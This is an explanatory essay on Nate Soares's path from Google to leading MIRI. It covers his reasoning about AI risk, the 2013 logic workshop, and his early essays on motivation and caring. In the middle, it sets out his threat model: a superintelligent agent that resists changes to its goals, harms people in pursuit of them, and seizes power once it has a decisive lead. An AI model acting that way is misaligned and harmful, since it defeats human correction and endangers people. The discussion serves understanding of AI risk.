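# How Nate Soares came to MIRI and became its executive director in 2015

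## Why did Soares decide to work on AI risk?

Nate Soares is an American computer scientist and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. He worked at Microsoft and Google before he entered the field, according to his publisher's author note, HBG Academic's *Nate Soares*, and he later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. Soares was a software engineer at Google in 2013 when he concluded that AI was the most important problem he could work on. He joined MIRI's staff in 2014 and became its executive director in June 2015. The main sources for his reasons are his own writings, a personal essay from early 2014 and an impersonal argument he published in July 2015, a few weeks after his appointment.

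### MIRI in 2013

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Malo Bourgon writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that they wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, then called "Friendly AI" and now called AI alignment.

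Outreach took up much of the next decade. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, started in 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, and launched LessWrong, the forum that grew out of them. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Under him, the institute sold the Summit and passed its rationality training to a separate organisation. In January 2013 it took its present name, which MIRI (2013) thought better suited to technical research.

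That April, MIRI (2013) announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI, whereas work on strategy rests on assumptions that many academics reject. One such mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in logic that stops a self-modifying system from easily proving that its next version will reason soundly. A programmer willing to learn logic could now contribute by working on such problems. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced about as much public Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined.

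### From better government to AI

Soares gave his own account in the essay *On saving the world* (2014), which closed a series of LessWrong posts on productivity. He wrote it about six months after changing his mind, partly for people who had asked how he came to share MIRI's mission, so it traces the steps to a conclusion he had already reached.

The oldest premise in Soares's reasoning is that people hold beliefs they do not act on. He traces this to his Catholic childhood in a small village, where the adults made a fuss over him when he was eight for taking seriously what they all professed. He became more convinced in ninth grade, when he learned how the United States government works. He had been programming for about eighteen months, and he assumed that clever people had designed society's most important system with at least the care that goes into good code. Instead, it looked arbitrary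 and full of loopholes, and it lacked the feature he thought most obvious, a way to test many reforms in parallel and adopt the ones that worked. War, injustice and disease now looked to him like products of neglect, a condition he calls "civilizational inadequacy".

Some readers of the essay disputed the example, pointing out that the framers of the Constitution had studied the loopholes of earlier systems. One pointed out that the individual states could, in theory, serve as the parallel tests Soares wanted. Soares had concluded from the example that nobody had thought hard about the design of government, but his later reasoning requires only that important problems can go unattended for a long time, which is easier to believe.

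At fourteen, Soares resolved to save the world, though he expected to fail. He reasoned that if everyone who cared gave up because success was so unlikely, the rare person who could succeed would never try. He later said that if one person's chance is one in a million, a million people had better be trying. A reader calculated that when *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 63 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6 million people. The reader admitted that the chances cannot be independent, and the formula also leaves out any damage done by those who fail. Another commenter was concerned about such damage, and recalled that communism had once looked, to a child reading about it, as if it really ought to work.

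Soares first planned to design a better social order. In 2005 a teacher introduced him to Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, and he stopped thinking about adjustments to government and began asking what ideal they should serve. He wanted a "meta-structure", an imperfect system that keeps correcting itself and works even with greedy and apathetic people living in it. He went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science, but found that it taught him about politicians and little about how nations work, so he switched to economics. He also studied computer science, because he loved it and because it would pay. He deliberately passed over mathematics because charisma and connections seemed more useful to a reformer.

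By the time he graduated, he thought the design was sound and the hard part was getting anyone to listen. Most people stopped following his reasoning several steps before the interesting part. So after work he wrote a book of cheap reforms and built a website, Simplifience, to teach readers to think clearly enough to follow him.

Soares's research for the website kept leading him to LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had already written a better version of what Soares was trying to write. For a long time Soares read only the essays that touched on his own ideas. He eventually paid attention because he saw Yudkowsky doing something he had attempted himself, which was to write at great length about seemingly unrelated subjects so that readers would not dismiss the conclusion on sight. The conclusion concerned an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve themselves or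 design better ones.

Soares quickly accepted the argument about AI risk because he already held most of its premises. He thought that society coordinates badly and that little can constrain a strong intelligence. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values, but because he was a moral relativist, he gave up that assumption easily. Once he also considered the stakes, he ranked AI above government as a problem to work on.

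Soares says the idea of runaway AI scared him less than realizing that, in nearly a decade of planning, he had never asked whether better social systems were the best way to achieve his goal. He had compared many solutions without ever comparing problems. He had not thought about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future.

Soares now risked doing the same with the next big problem he met. He writes that he started over and watched for particular errors. Because he had learned about AI risk through Yudkowsky, he expected to lean towards Yudkowsky's view. He knew that a good story makes a chain of events seem more likely than it is, even though each added event lowers the probability of the whole chain (the conjunction fallacy). Enormous stakes can also make people feel they must act on even a tiny probability, a trap that philosophers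 call Pascal's mugging. He also tried not to rely too much on the "inside view", a judgement based on the details of one case without considering how similar cases turned out. The process took many months, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

It is a good list, but Soares doesn't show how he worked through it. He names no rival problem that he weighed against AI and no estimate that he changed, and he ended up agreeing with the author he had resolved to be wary of. That outcome doesn't count against him, since a sound argument would survive such a check, but readers can't tell from it whether the check was careful or lenient. The new cause also suited him, as his candid account of his feelings shows, which is another reason for caution. Agreeing with MIRI felt like skipping ahead ten years, because others had already found an audience for the unfamiliar ideas, and reading mathematics textbooks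 was "joyfully easy" compared with persuading the whole world.

However, he told a commenter that he had badly wanted reform to win. He gave it up when he saw that most of his skills would transfer and that he lacked the powerful friends that reform would require. He also feared that the most he could do about AI was earn to give (take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary), and he writes that he would have done it.

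In a sharper challenge, one commenter asked whether, if most existential risk lies far off, better decision-making in society would protect the future more than any direct work. Soares replied that he would have stayed with coordination if he had thought AI was millennia away. But he put AI at "decades-to-centuries", and said new social systems would take about as long even if all went well. He added that a friendly AI would solve the coordination problems too. The commenter answered that a society that coordinates well is also more likely to build AI safely. That seems right, and Soares later moved some way towards this view. In June 2015, in an open question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to find the most effective ways to help others, he gave policy work and international coordination as his example of a badly neglected task in reducing existential risk.

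Another commenter questioned Soares's claim, near the end of the essay, that "we hold the entire future of the universe in our hands". If an argument makes you one in 10^80, the commenter replied, you should suspect the argument and suppose that something unknown keeps civilisations from spreading through the cosmos. Somebody else answered that ordinary evidence overcomes odds of that size all the time, since anyone who flips a coin 266 times sees a sequence whose probability was about 1 in 10^80. The first commenter replied that some sequence had to come up, and that a founding role in cosmic history is more like 266 heads in a row.

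Soares doesn't need to settle that dispute. The case for working on AI risk depends on cosmic stakes only if the probability of disaster is tiny, and he did not think it was. In the 2015 session he described the default path as leading almost entirely to unfriendly AI. Given that estimate, the lives of people already born are reason enough to work on the problem.

### The case without the autobiography

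He gave his reasons for that estimate in *Four Background Claims*, a July 2015 post where he set out the premises behind MIRI's mission and answered an opponent of each.

Soares starts from the claim that humans have a very general ability to solve problems across different domains. He calls this ability intelligence, without formally defining it. His evidence is that people readily master fields utterly foreign to their ancestors. The rival view, versions of which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules. On that view, computers will keep getting better at tasks like chess or driving but never become generally intelligent, because there is no general ability for them to acquire. Soares accepts that intelligence has parts. He claims only that together they make humans far more adaptable than chimpanzees, which is hard to dispute.

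He also argues that some key part of this ability evolved within the few million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, so a relatively short list of insights might be enough to build it. Versatility alone does not support that conclusion, because a large stock of modules, together with a culture that passes on what each generation learns, might make people just as adaptable.

A single language model in 2026 can write software, translate and work on advanced mathematics, which would be surprising if machines could only improve at one narrow task at a time. Someone on Hanson's side can still describe such a model as a bundle of many learned skills. This is therefore stronger evidence against the forecast that came with the modular view than against the view itself, and it doesn't prove the claim about a short list of insights.

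Soares answers three doubts about whether machines could go far beyond human intelligence. The first is that brains do something special. He replies that brains are physical systems, and that on certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis a computer can reproduce the input and output of any physical system. Conscious experience might be an exception, but it would matter only if machines could not solve problems without it. The second doubt is that intelligence is too complex to program for many centuries. He replies that the genus *Homo* split off only 2.8 million years ago, too recently for natural selection to have added anything extremely complicated. The third is that humans are already near the limit of intelligence, which he thinks would be as surprising as aeroplanes being unable to outfly birds. Physics seems to allow a simulated brain that runs thousands of times faster than a living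 one, and Soares finds it hard to believe that a team thinking at a thousand times normal speed would not outperform the same team at normal speed, even if it sometimes had to wait for experiments.

The evolutionary reply is weaker than it looks, because a short final stretch of evolution shows that the last addition was small but not how complicated everything underneath it is. Soares sees this and uses the cleverness of dolphins to argue that the foundations were already present in a mouse-sized ancestor they share with us. That leaves the question of how hard it is to build a mouse, and his answer relies on the pace of AI research, which was a bet in 2015. When asked for a date in the June session, he gave a 90 per cent range of 5 to 80 years, barring global catastrophe, and added that he did not know.

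The bet has gone well. AI systems now match skilled people at a good deal of intellectual work, so the view that this would take many centuries is hard to defend. But Soares thought people would come to "comprehend and program" intelligence, and engineers instead trained large networks on enormous amounts of data and only partly understand how the results work. AI that far exceeds humans in every field is still a forecast, which Soares now supports by pointing to the field's record. He told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that people could once have dismissed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a method that would never scale up to superintelligence. That method didn't have to scale, because researchers invented language models.

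Soares next argues that intelligence brings power. Humans use theirs to fill their surroundings with refrigerators, cars and cities, so he expects more intelligent systems to have more say over the future. The opponent he answers here thinks that no machine could outcompete humanity as a whole, and that AI systems would have to join the economy and trade like everyone else. Soares agrees that they would trade at first. A system built to collect stamps, for example, would start by acquiring money to buy them. But he argues that a selfish agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. A system with a decisive lead (in his extreme example, one with nanomachines that turn any matter into stamps) would have no reason to pay. He adds that the side with better technology has often dominated in human conflicts, and that software could coordinate much faster than people do.

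Soares called this his most uncertain claim, though he still thought the answer was clearly yes. The uncertainty is about how far ahead one AI system could get. It could take what it wanted only if it got well ahead of everyone else, including other AI systems, before they reacted, and that depends on how fast AI improves itself. Soares told the June 2015 session that he expected a "fast takeoff". Ryan Carey, the host, suggested that self-improvement might bring small returns around the human level and large ones only much later. Soares replied that if he had a readable copy of his own source code, money to speed up his thinking and the power to copy himself, he would become superintelligent pretty quickly. He made an exception for a world in which hardware was the limit, but he did not think it looked like the bottleneck. That view is harder to accept now that companies train their models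 in vast data centres.

People can doubt this point and still care about AI risk. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, very compelling. He also drafted a separate critique of the classic arguments for a fast takeoff, but he still considered AI safety a high priority. These views are compatible because many AI systems together could shape the future without any one of them seizing it. Soares has moved the other way. In the interview with Raskin, he called the case for catastrophe a "slam dunk", and his top guess was that a full superintelligence would need a week to take over.

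Soares accepts that a machine this powerful could work out what humans value, but he denies that it would act on that knowledge. Some people expect that it would, and they argue that humans have become more peaceful and tolerant as they became smarter. In his picture, one part of the system predicts how the world would look after each available action. Another part ranks these predictions by the system's current standard, and the system takes the action that ranks highest. It ranks rewriting its own goals in the same way. A machine whose standard is a world without cancer will change that standard only if it predicts that the change would help to cure cancer. If the fastest way it can find to cure cancer involves kidnapping people for experiments, it will kidnap them, and it will resist anyone who tries to alter it, because alterations would slow it down.

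The reasoning holds for a machine of this design, but real systems may not have that design. Soares wrote that computers do exactly what you programmed them to do. That description fits a trained network poorly, because nobody writes down its goals and it may have no single standard for ranking outcomes. Engineers are less likely to give a network one literal goal to pursue to the end, but they are also less able to check what it picked up in training. What Soares said to Raskin fits such systems better. He said that malice is no easier to put in than benevolence, and that the makers may get neither, just something strange. Language models that describe human values well don't refute him, because he had granted from the start that machines could have this knowledge. He overreaches at the end of the post, where he writes that superintelligent systems will have either an extremely positive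 impact or an extremely negative one. "Not beneficial by default" also covers milder failures, and he gives no argument there for leaving them out.

The four claims, if true, make AI important, but a software engineer at Google would still have to ask whether other people were already dealing with the problem. Soares's post addresses this only in a remark near the end, that billions of dollars were going into more capable AI and comparatively little into safety. Yudkowsky was blunter in October 2013, when he explained MIRI's mission to the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, and that the mission was therefore to "just go do it". Soares had believed something very similar about government since he was fourteen, which helps to explain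 why he read a general argument about AI as a reason to change his own work.

He would also have to ask whether anyone could do useful work so early. At the June 2015 session, someone asked Soares about an article in which Peter Hurford, a writer on effective altruism, argued for scepticism about unproven causes. Soares replied that nobody in 1942, with the Manhattan Project under way, would have called research on containing nuclear reactions speculative, and that in 2015 thousands of people were already building AI as fast as they could. But the physicists of 1942 knew that a chain reaction was possible and roughly what they had to build, and Soares, with his range of 5 to 80 years, could not claim to know as much about AI.

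## How did he get from Google to the head of MIRI?

Soares began studying mathematics on 11 August 2013, in his spare time while working at Google in Seattle. He attended a research workshop in December 2013, became an unpaid associate in January 2014 and took a full-time research post that April. He was running MIRI less than twenty-two months after he began studying.

### Four months of textbooks

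MIRI published a list of courses for people who hoped to contribute. Soares, who had passed over mathematics at college, worked through much of it. By 12 December he had started seven textbooks and finished five.

In one of his LessWrong posts on productivity, he put the total at just under 500 hours. He also gave weekly figures of 30 to 40 hours, falling to between 5 and 15 in November. Over the whole period of about seventeen and a half weeks, those figures add up to between about 420 and 600 hours, so his total is plausible. It averages some 28 hours a week on top of a full-time job, and he acknowledged that his work and health suffered.

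Although only Soares could count his hours, others could judge the result. On 13 December, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, he posted a walkthrough of a technical paper by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff. The paper is about how an AI system that builds successors, which build their own successors in turn, could trust the later systems to keep its goals. MIRI opened a workshop on this problem the next day.

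### The December 2013 workshop

The workshop, MIRI's sixth, ran from 14 to 20 December. Its two themes were the Löbian obstacle and how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Suppose an AI system may act, or rewrite its own code, only after proving that the step is safe. To approve a new version of itself, it would naturally argue that the new version will also act only on proofs. But that argument works only if everything the new version proves is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove, for every sentence, that if the system proves the sentence, the sentence is true. The AI therefore cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

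Herreshoff had found a partial way round, an endless series of systems in which each one trusts the next instead of itself. The series was consistent, but it also proved some false statements. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein (2013) used what the participants called the "procrastination paradox" to explain why any such series must prove false statements. In the paradox, each agent uses one of the systems, and all the agents have the goal that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. An agent presses the button itself only if it cannot prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have found a proof that somebody presses it later, and it trusts the second agent's proofs. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever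 presses the button.

The participants repaired the series by weakening the trust, so that each system proves only that the next one is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. This is still enough for claims of the form "every number passes this test", if a computer can run the test on any given number. If such a claim were false, some number would fail, and a system that had "proved" the claim could also prove the failure and so contradict itself. A goal such as keeping the world from being destroyed before a certain date can take this form, but the goal that somebody eventually presses a button can't, because no amount of waiting would prove it false.

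"Fallenstein's monster" combined the repaired series with parametric polymorphism so that agents could also handle goals that do not obviously fit the form. It was named for looking "rather grafted together", and Fallenstein hoped to replace it with something prettier. Fallenstein also acknowledged that a realistic AI would have to reason with probabilities, so the monster was a step towards understanding trust between idealised agents, not a design that anyone could build.

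Participants wrote up their results in seven short reports during the workshop and the days after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Soares as the author of the report on the monster. MIRI later counted the idea among Fallenstein's contributions, so Soares should not get the main credit for it. But four months after he started on the textbooks, he could follow a new result in logic closely enough to explain it to other researchers. That was one of the skills MIRI lacked, and MIRI mentioned his writing when it announced his hiring in March.

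### Donating or doing research

In January 2014 MIRI invited Soares to become a research associate, an unpaid outside collaborator. A reader of his productivity post assumed he was leaving Google and asked why he didn't stay and donate much of his salary. Soares explained that he would do the research alongside his day job. He then had to explain why he would stay at Google when he could spend those hours on MIRI's work.

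He replied that Google paid him for the hours and that he gave MIRI a fair portion of his salary. He had not been doing research long enough to be confident that it was worth more than his donations. He also needed money to live on, and MIRI could afford few full-time researchers. If it did hire more, he wrote, he "should certainly not be at the top of the list".

On 13 March MIRI announced that it had hired Soares and Fallenstein. Muehlhauser told guests at a party that they could mark the date on their timelines as the month when "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team". He was hardly exaggerating, since few people at MIRI had been doing research a few months earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky asked in October 2013 who was doing what. At the time, Yudkowsky was about to describe a set of open problems, Paul Christiano was working on probability in mathematics,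 and Muehlhauser and two colleagues were running the administration and the workshops. Soares started work on 1 April.

The job offer settled Soares's worries about money and about his place in the queue. It was also evidence on the harder question of whether his research was worth more than his donations. MIRI would have to pay him a salary and might lose his donations, so its managers presumably thought his work was worth more than both combined. But they could not be impartial about their own recruit, and they had seen little of his research. A year later, at a reader's request, Soares returned to the question and listed everything he had produced. The list showed that he had worked hard, but he did not compare his output with what his donations might have paid for.

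### A year as a research fellow

Much of the early work followed on from the workshop. Soares and Fallenstein had proved in an earlier paper that certain agents can approve successors like themselves if they can first prove some basic facts about their surroundings. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) proved that one kind of causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, provides surroundings where agents can prove those facts. Most of the report translates the earlier proof into new terms and simplifies the conditions, and the work is far from being applied to any machine.

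MIRI's main product that year was its technical agenda, a statement of the problems it thought researchers should solve first. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, has a separate section on trust in successors, under the name "Vingean reflection". Soares also wrote six supporting papers and compiled a research guide for students who wanted to enter the field.

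MIRI prepared its research agenda for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The conference produced an open letter on AI and a document on research priorities. According to Soares, the document cited MIRI's agenda extensively. This was a success for a group that had begun hiring a research team only ten months earlier, but it did not mean that the conference agreed with MIRI's approach. Karnofsky, who relied on attendees' reports, noted that the letter was broad and did not clearly endorse the arguments of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

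Soares's two summaries of the year differ. In April 2015 he wrote that he had produced twelve papers, nine as primary author and three as secondary author. Introducing himself as director at the end of May, he counted a dozen papers, "half as primary author". He also listed five conferences in April, but Puerto Rico and five others in May. He did not explain the differences. He may have reclassified some of the papers he wrote with Fallenstein, or been careless. It is safer to say that he produced about a dozen papers, at least half of them as primary author. One admiring reader in April thought he had written the nine papers alone, which Soares had never said.

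### Muehlhauser's departure

On 6 May 2015, in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell because of his "passion for doing research". He wrote that he had held a research post at the institute when the board asked him to become director in 2011, and that he had been reluctant to give it up. He promised to remain a donor and close adviser, and nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel.

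His new employer had once been one of MIRI's best-known critics. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He thought that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating.

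Part of his case was about the research itself. He wrote that even if the institute designed an AI with a "Friendly" goal, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. This is a serious objection to the kind of work Soares later did, which looked for proofs about machines that did not exist. A defender could answer that the theory might reveal mistakes before anyone had a machine to test, but theory would then help with experiments rather than replace them.

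Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default. A systems administrator commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that tools tend to become agents. Once a program gave reliable answers, the administrator would routinely let it act on them with as little human input as possible. Companies have since done much the same with language models, which they first sold as chatbots and now also sell as agents.

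His remaining complaints were about competence. He saw signs that the organisation was ineffective and no particular evidence that its staff were suited to such an ambitious task. Muehlhauser, who had been director for about six months, largely agreed with these criticisms of the institute's past. He recalled phoning its advisers after his appointment and being told by most of them that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

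By early 2015 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger, as he explained a year later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that if few experts supported MIRI, the rest must have good arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most experts had no such arguments and were just not interested. He expected them to ignore or dismiss *Superintelligence*, and its warm reception surprised him. The reports from Puerto Rico then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He added that MIRI had become better run, and he credited Muehlhauser for it.

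So Muehlhauser was joining people who had come to take the problem seriously. In 2011, GiveWell had set up a branch for causes that its usual methods could not measure. By 2015 this branch was the Open Philanthropy Project, a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000. The project separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. This is why MIRI's announcements say Muehlhauser was going to GiveWell, while Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* page says he joined Coefficient Giving in 2015.

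He began there as a research analyst, which was the work he had said he wanted, and studied subjects from forecasting to animal consciousness. He later moved into grantmaking and is now managing director for AI governance and international policy. His portfolio also included American AI policy until July 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take it over.

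### The board's choice

Muehlhauser announced Soares as his successor, with the unanimous support of the board, on which Muehlhauser sat. He called Soares the "top choice" and praised his commitment, technical ability and work ethic. He also wrote that Soares learned new skills quickly, worked well with others, communicated clearly and could think about strategy. Colleagues can observe most of these qualities in a researcher. Muehlhauser also mentioned "other aspects of executive capability" but gave no example of Soares managing staff or a budget.

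Soares wrote in his introduction that this was his first professional leadership role. He said he had previously led a school robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres, been president of an entrepreneurs' club and co-founded "a startup or two". He added that he was grateful he could call on the board, the advisers and Muehlhauser.

The board had taken a bigger risk in 2011 on Muehlhauser, a recent intern with no management experience. He said he had handled almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing as they said. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never been able to run the institute and that the people he had hoped would do it had not succeeded either. Given that history, Soares was a reasonable choice, since he learned quickly and already knew the research. He also had an easier start, because Muehlhauser and the management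 team had spent the previous year or so tightening up the institute's daily operations.

The choice left MIRI with less research time, because one of its two full-time recruits from the 2013 workshops would now spend much of his week on management. Muehlhauser acknowledged this in the announcement, wrote that MIRI would need more researchers and executives, and invited people to apply.

In *MIRI's New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) sent congratulations from the Future of Life Institute, whose Puerto Rico conference had given Soares's agenda its first large audience. Soares spent several weeks talking with Muehlhauser and took over on 1 June 2015, fourteen months after joining the staff.

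## What did the early Minding Our Way essays argue?

Soares started his blog, Minding Our Way, in 2014, after joining MIRI's staff. The opening post has no date, but it recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer, so he probably wrote it around the middle of the year. In *Minding our way to the heavens*, Soares wrote that he wanted to share what he learned as he tried to improve himself, and to discuss "the careful creation of superintelligence" and whatever else a bright future requires. The title is a pun on these two purposes. He also copied in some of his LessWrong posts, including some he wrote before starting the blog.

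Most of the early essays are about self-improvement, but they also bear on the second purpose. Someone who works on AI risk may spend decades on a danger nobody can see yet, and Soares wanted to know what could keep a person working on it.

### Dark arts

The copied posts included the January 2014 productivity series, which ended with "On saving the world". Soares attributed his months of intense study partly to a long habit of hard work and partly to some odder methods, which he described in *Dark Arts of Rationality*.

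Soares starts from the fact that people cannot just decide to be motivated. They work harder at things they enjoy for their own sake than at things they do only to get something else. His example is a woman who practises the sitar only because she wants to be a rock star. She cuts corners, and her songs are trite. She would play better if she came to love music for itself, so she has a reason to change what she wants even if her goal is to be a rock star.

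Soares went on to recommend believing some false things on purpose. He knew his willpower ran out, but while studying he told himself it didn't, which kept him from giving up at the first sign of tiredness. He kept such beliefs in mental "compartments" and advised readers to check them regularly against what they really thought.

He went further with AI, convincing his intuitions that unfriendly AI would arrive within fifteen years because he worked harder when he felt that way. On reflection, he thought it was one possibility among many, on a timescale of decades. He reasoned that the world gets more done when each researcher specialises, and that people find it hard to specialise in a problem that feels like only one of ten. He called this last method unhealthy and did not generally recommend it.

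Several readers thought the false beliefs were unnecessary. A musician can throw herself into her music while remembering why she took it up. Soares eventually agreed. He added a note at the top of the essay disowning it and telling readers they could have all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics", meaning without believing anything false. One reader checked archived copies and dated the note to between April and June 2023.

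Another reader had tried the fifteen-year method and reported burnout, as well as trouble changing their mind about anything they already felt sure of. One case doesn't show how common the burnout is, but the second problem follows from the method, because a belief that someone holds for motivation will not change when the evidence does. That is a serious drawback for a researcher whose choice of problem depends partly on how soon AI will arrive.

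By the autumn of 2014 Soares was also writing about gentler methods. He listed one post from those months, "Productivity through self-loyalty", as related reading in *Replacing Guilt* (2022), a collection of his later essays on guilt.

### Daniel and the oiled birds

In *On caring*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 October 2014, Soares advises people to act on problems even when they are too large to feel. He no longer tries to make the feeling match the size of the problem.

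Soares observes that he would feel much the same whether you told him that a million or a billion Earths would fit inside the star Sirius. Concern for other people is limited in the same way. He guesses that his "care-o-meter", his name for the feeling of caring, was made for about 150 people, and it cannot become a billion times stronger for a billion people.

Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky describes a study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88, which works out to four cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

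In another example, Soares imagines Daniel, a college student, shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Daniel pictures an oiled bird at his feet and decides that he would spend three minutes washing it to save it, or pay $3 for someone else to do so. He then multiplies by the many thousands of birds oiled in the spill, rather than asking himself how he feels about the whole spill. He concludes that saving them all is worth at least two months of hard work or $50,000 to him.

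Those two figures don't match. At $3 a bird, $50,000 covers about 16,700 birds, and washing them at three minutes each takes about 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. To finish in two months, Daniel would have to wash birds for almost fourteen hours every day. The error doesn't affect the argument, because Soares offers both figures as minimums and either one is far more than Daniel would have felt like giving.

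Daniel then gives the birds nothing. Once he has multiplied for birds, he has to do the same for hunger, war, disease and the future of civilisation, and he finds that each of these also deserves more than he has. He still thinks a bird's life is worth more than $3, but he can't spend the $3 on a bird when other problems need it more.

From the outside, Daniel looks like someone who doesn't care. Soares contrasts him with Alice, a software engineer who gives $20 to a charity when its fundraisers corner her in the street and avoids their eyes the next month. Alice has never considered dropping everything for the cause, whereas Daniel has considered it and found too many causes. Soares thinks prominent altruists are more like Daniel. Their feelings are no stronger than other people's, but they have learned to trust the numbers instead, much as brave people act while afraid.

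Daniel can use the multiplication to estimate how much a problem matters, but not how much good his own money or work would do there. A smaller problem may be the better choice if it is easier to solve or if nobody else is working on it. *On caring* says little about this. Soares describes the desperation of someone who would gladly spend a lifetime on the world's hundredth biggest problem but has 99 bigger ones to deal with first, as if size alone determined the order. He asks what to do and answers that he doesn't really know yet, and he suggests GiveWell and MIRI among the places to start.

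### Does caring multiply?

One LessWrong reader answered with a parody in which Daniel, who grew up poor, was once overjoyed to find $20 on the pavement. If he multiplied that joy by a million, he would have to become a Wall Street trader instead of a teacher. But each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty, and perhaps the ten-thousandth bird likewise matters less than the first.

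Another reader replied that there are far more oiled birds than Daniel could save. If the spill oiled 54,700 birds, saving one barely changes how many still need saving, so saving the next should be worth about as much. On those figures, Daniel's $50,000 would save three in ten of the oiled birds, enough for the value to fall somewhat. But those are a tiny share of all the birds alive, which is presumably the total that matters to someone who cares about birds. A third reader noted that if the value still fell with each bird Daniel himself had saved, he would care about himself and not the birds.

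Some people don't value individual birds at all. One reader would not have spent $3 on a bird but would have paid to prevent a mass death, because they cared about species and nature reserves. Multiplying the value of one bird by the number of birds gives the wrong answer for this reader. The argument works only for things people value individually, so human lives, which Soares begins with, are a much better example.

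One commenter raised a harder objection, that the care-o-meter isn't broken. On this view, Daniel cares exactly as much as he feels and merely wishes he cared more. The commenter compared him to a patient who doesn't want a fever and so blames the thermometer. The bird study partly answers this objection, because a thermometer that barely moved when the heat rose a hundredfold would be a bad one. But the study doesn't show whether Daniel should make his feelings consistent by caring more about the spill or less about the single bird.

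Soares trusts the feeling about the single bird because that feeling was made for small numbers. In the spring of 2015 he added another reason. He felt more for his friends than for strangers, but he also disapproved of caring less about someone because of an accident of time and place, and he sided with fairness over the feelings. He admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive and that someone else might side with the feelings. He was right to concede so much, because multiplication can show people what their concern for others adds up to but can't give them that concern.

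In *On 'On Caring'*, a reader who admires the essay explains why it doesn't move them. They have no strong feelings about people who might exist one day, and would be as content with a world of 800 million people as with one of 80 billion. They also see no reason to put reducing suffering above everything else, since a lifetime would not be enough for mathematics or music either.

The first point weakens Soares's argument less than it seems to, because he mentions not only quadrillions of possible future people but also billions who are suffering today, far more than anyone can feel for. The second point is a good one. Even if a problem deserves more than anyone has, it doesn't follow that each person must give it everything. Someone with several goals can divide their time among them without contradicting themselves, so the reader needn't worry that giving only now and then is inconsistent.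 Soares himself says that nobody has to share his view to be a good person.

### Working without guilt

Someone who accepts the argument may end up like Daniel, feeling responsible for every problem in the world with no hope of solving most of them. Guilt is an obvious result. Soares had already warned in *On caring* that guilt was a poor long-term motive, and on 19 April 2015 he began a series on how to do without it.

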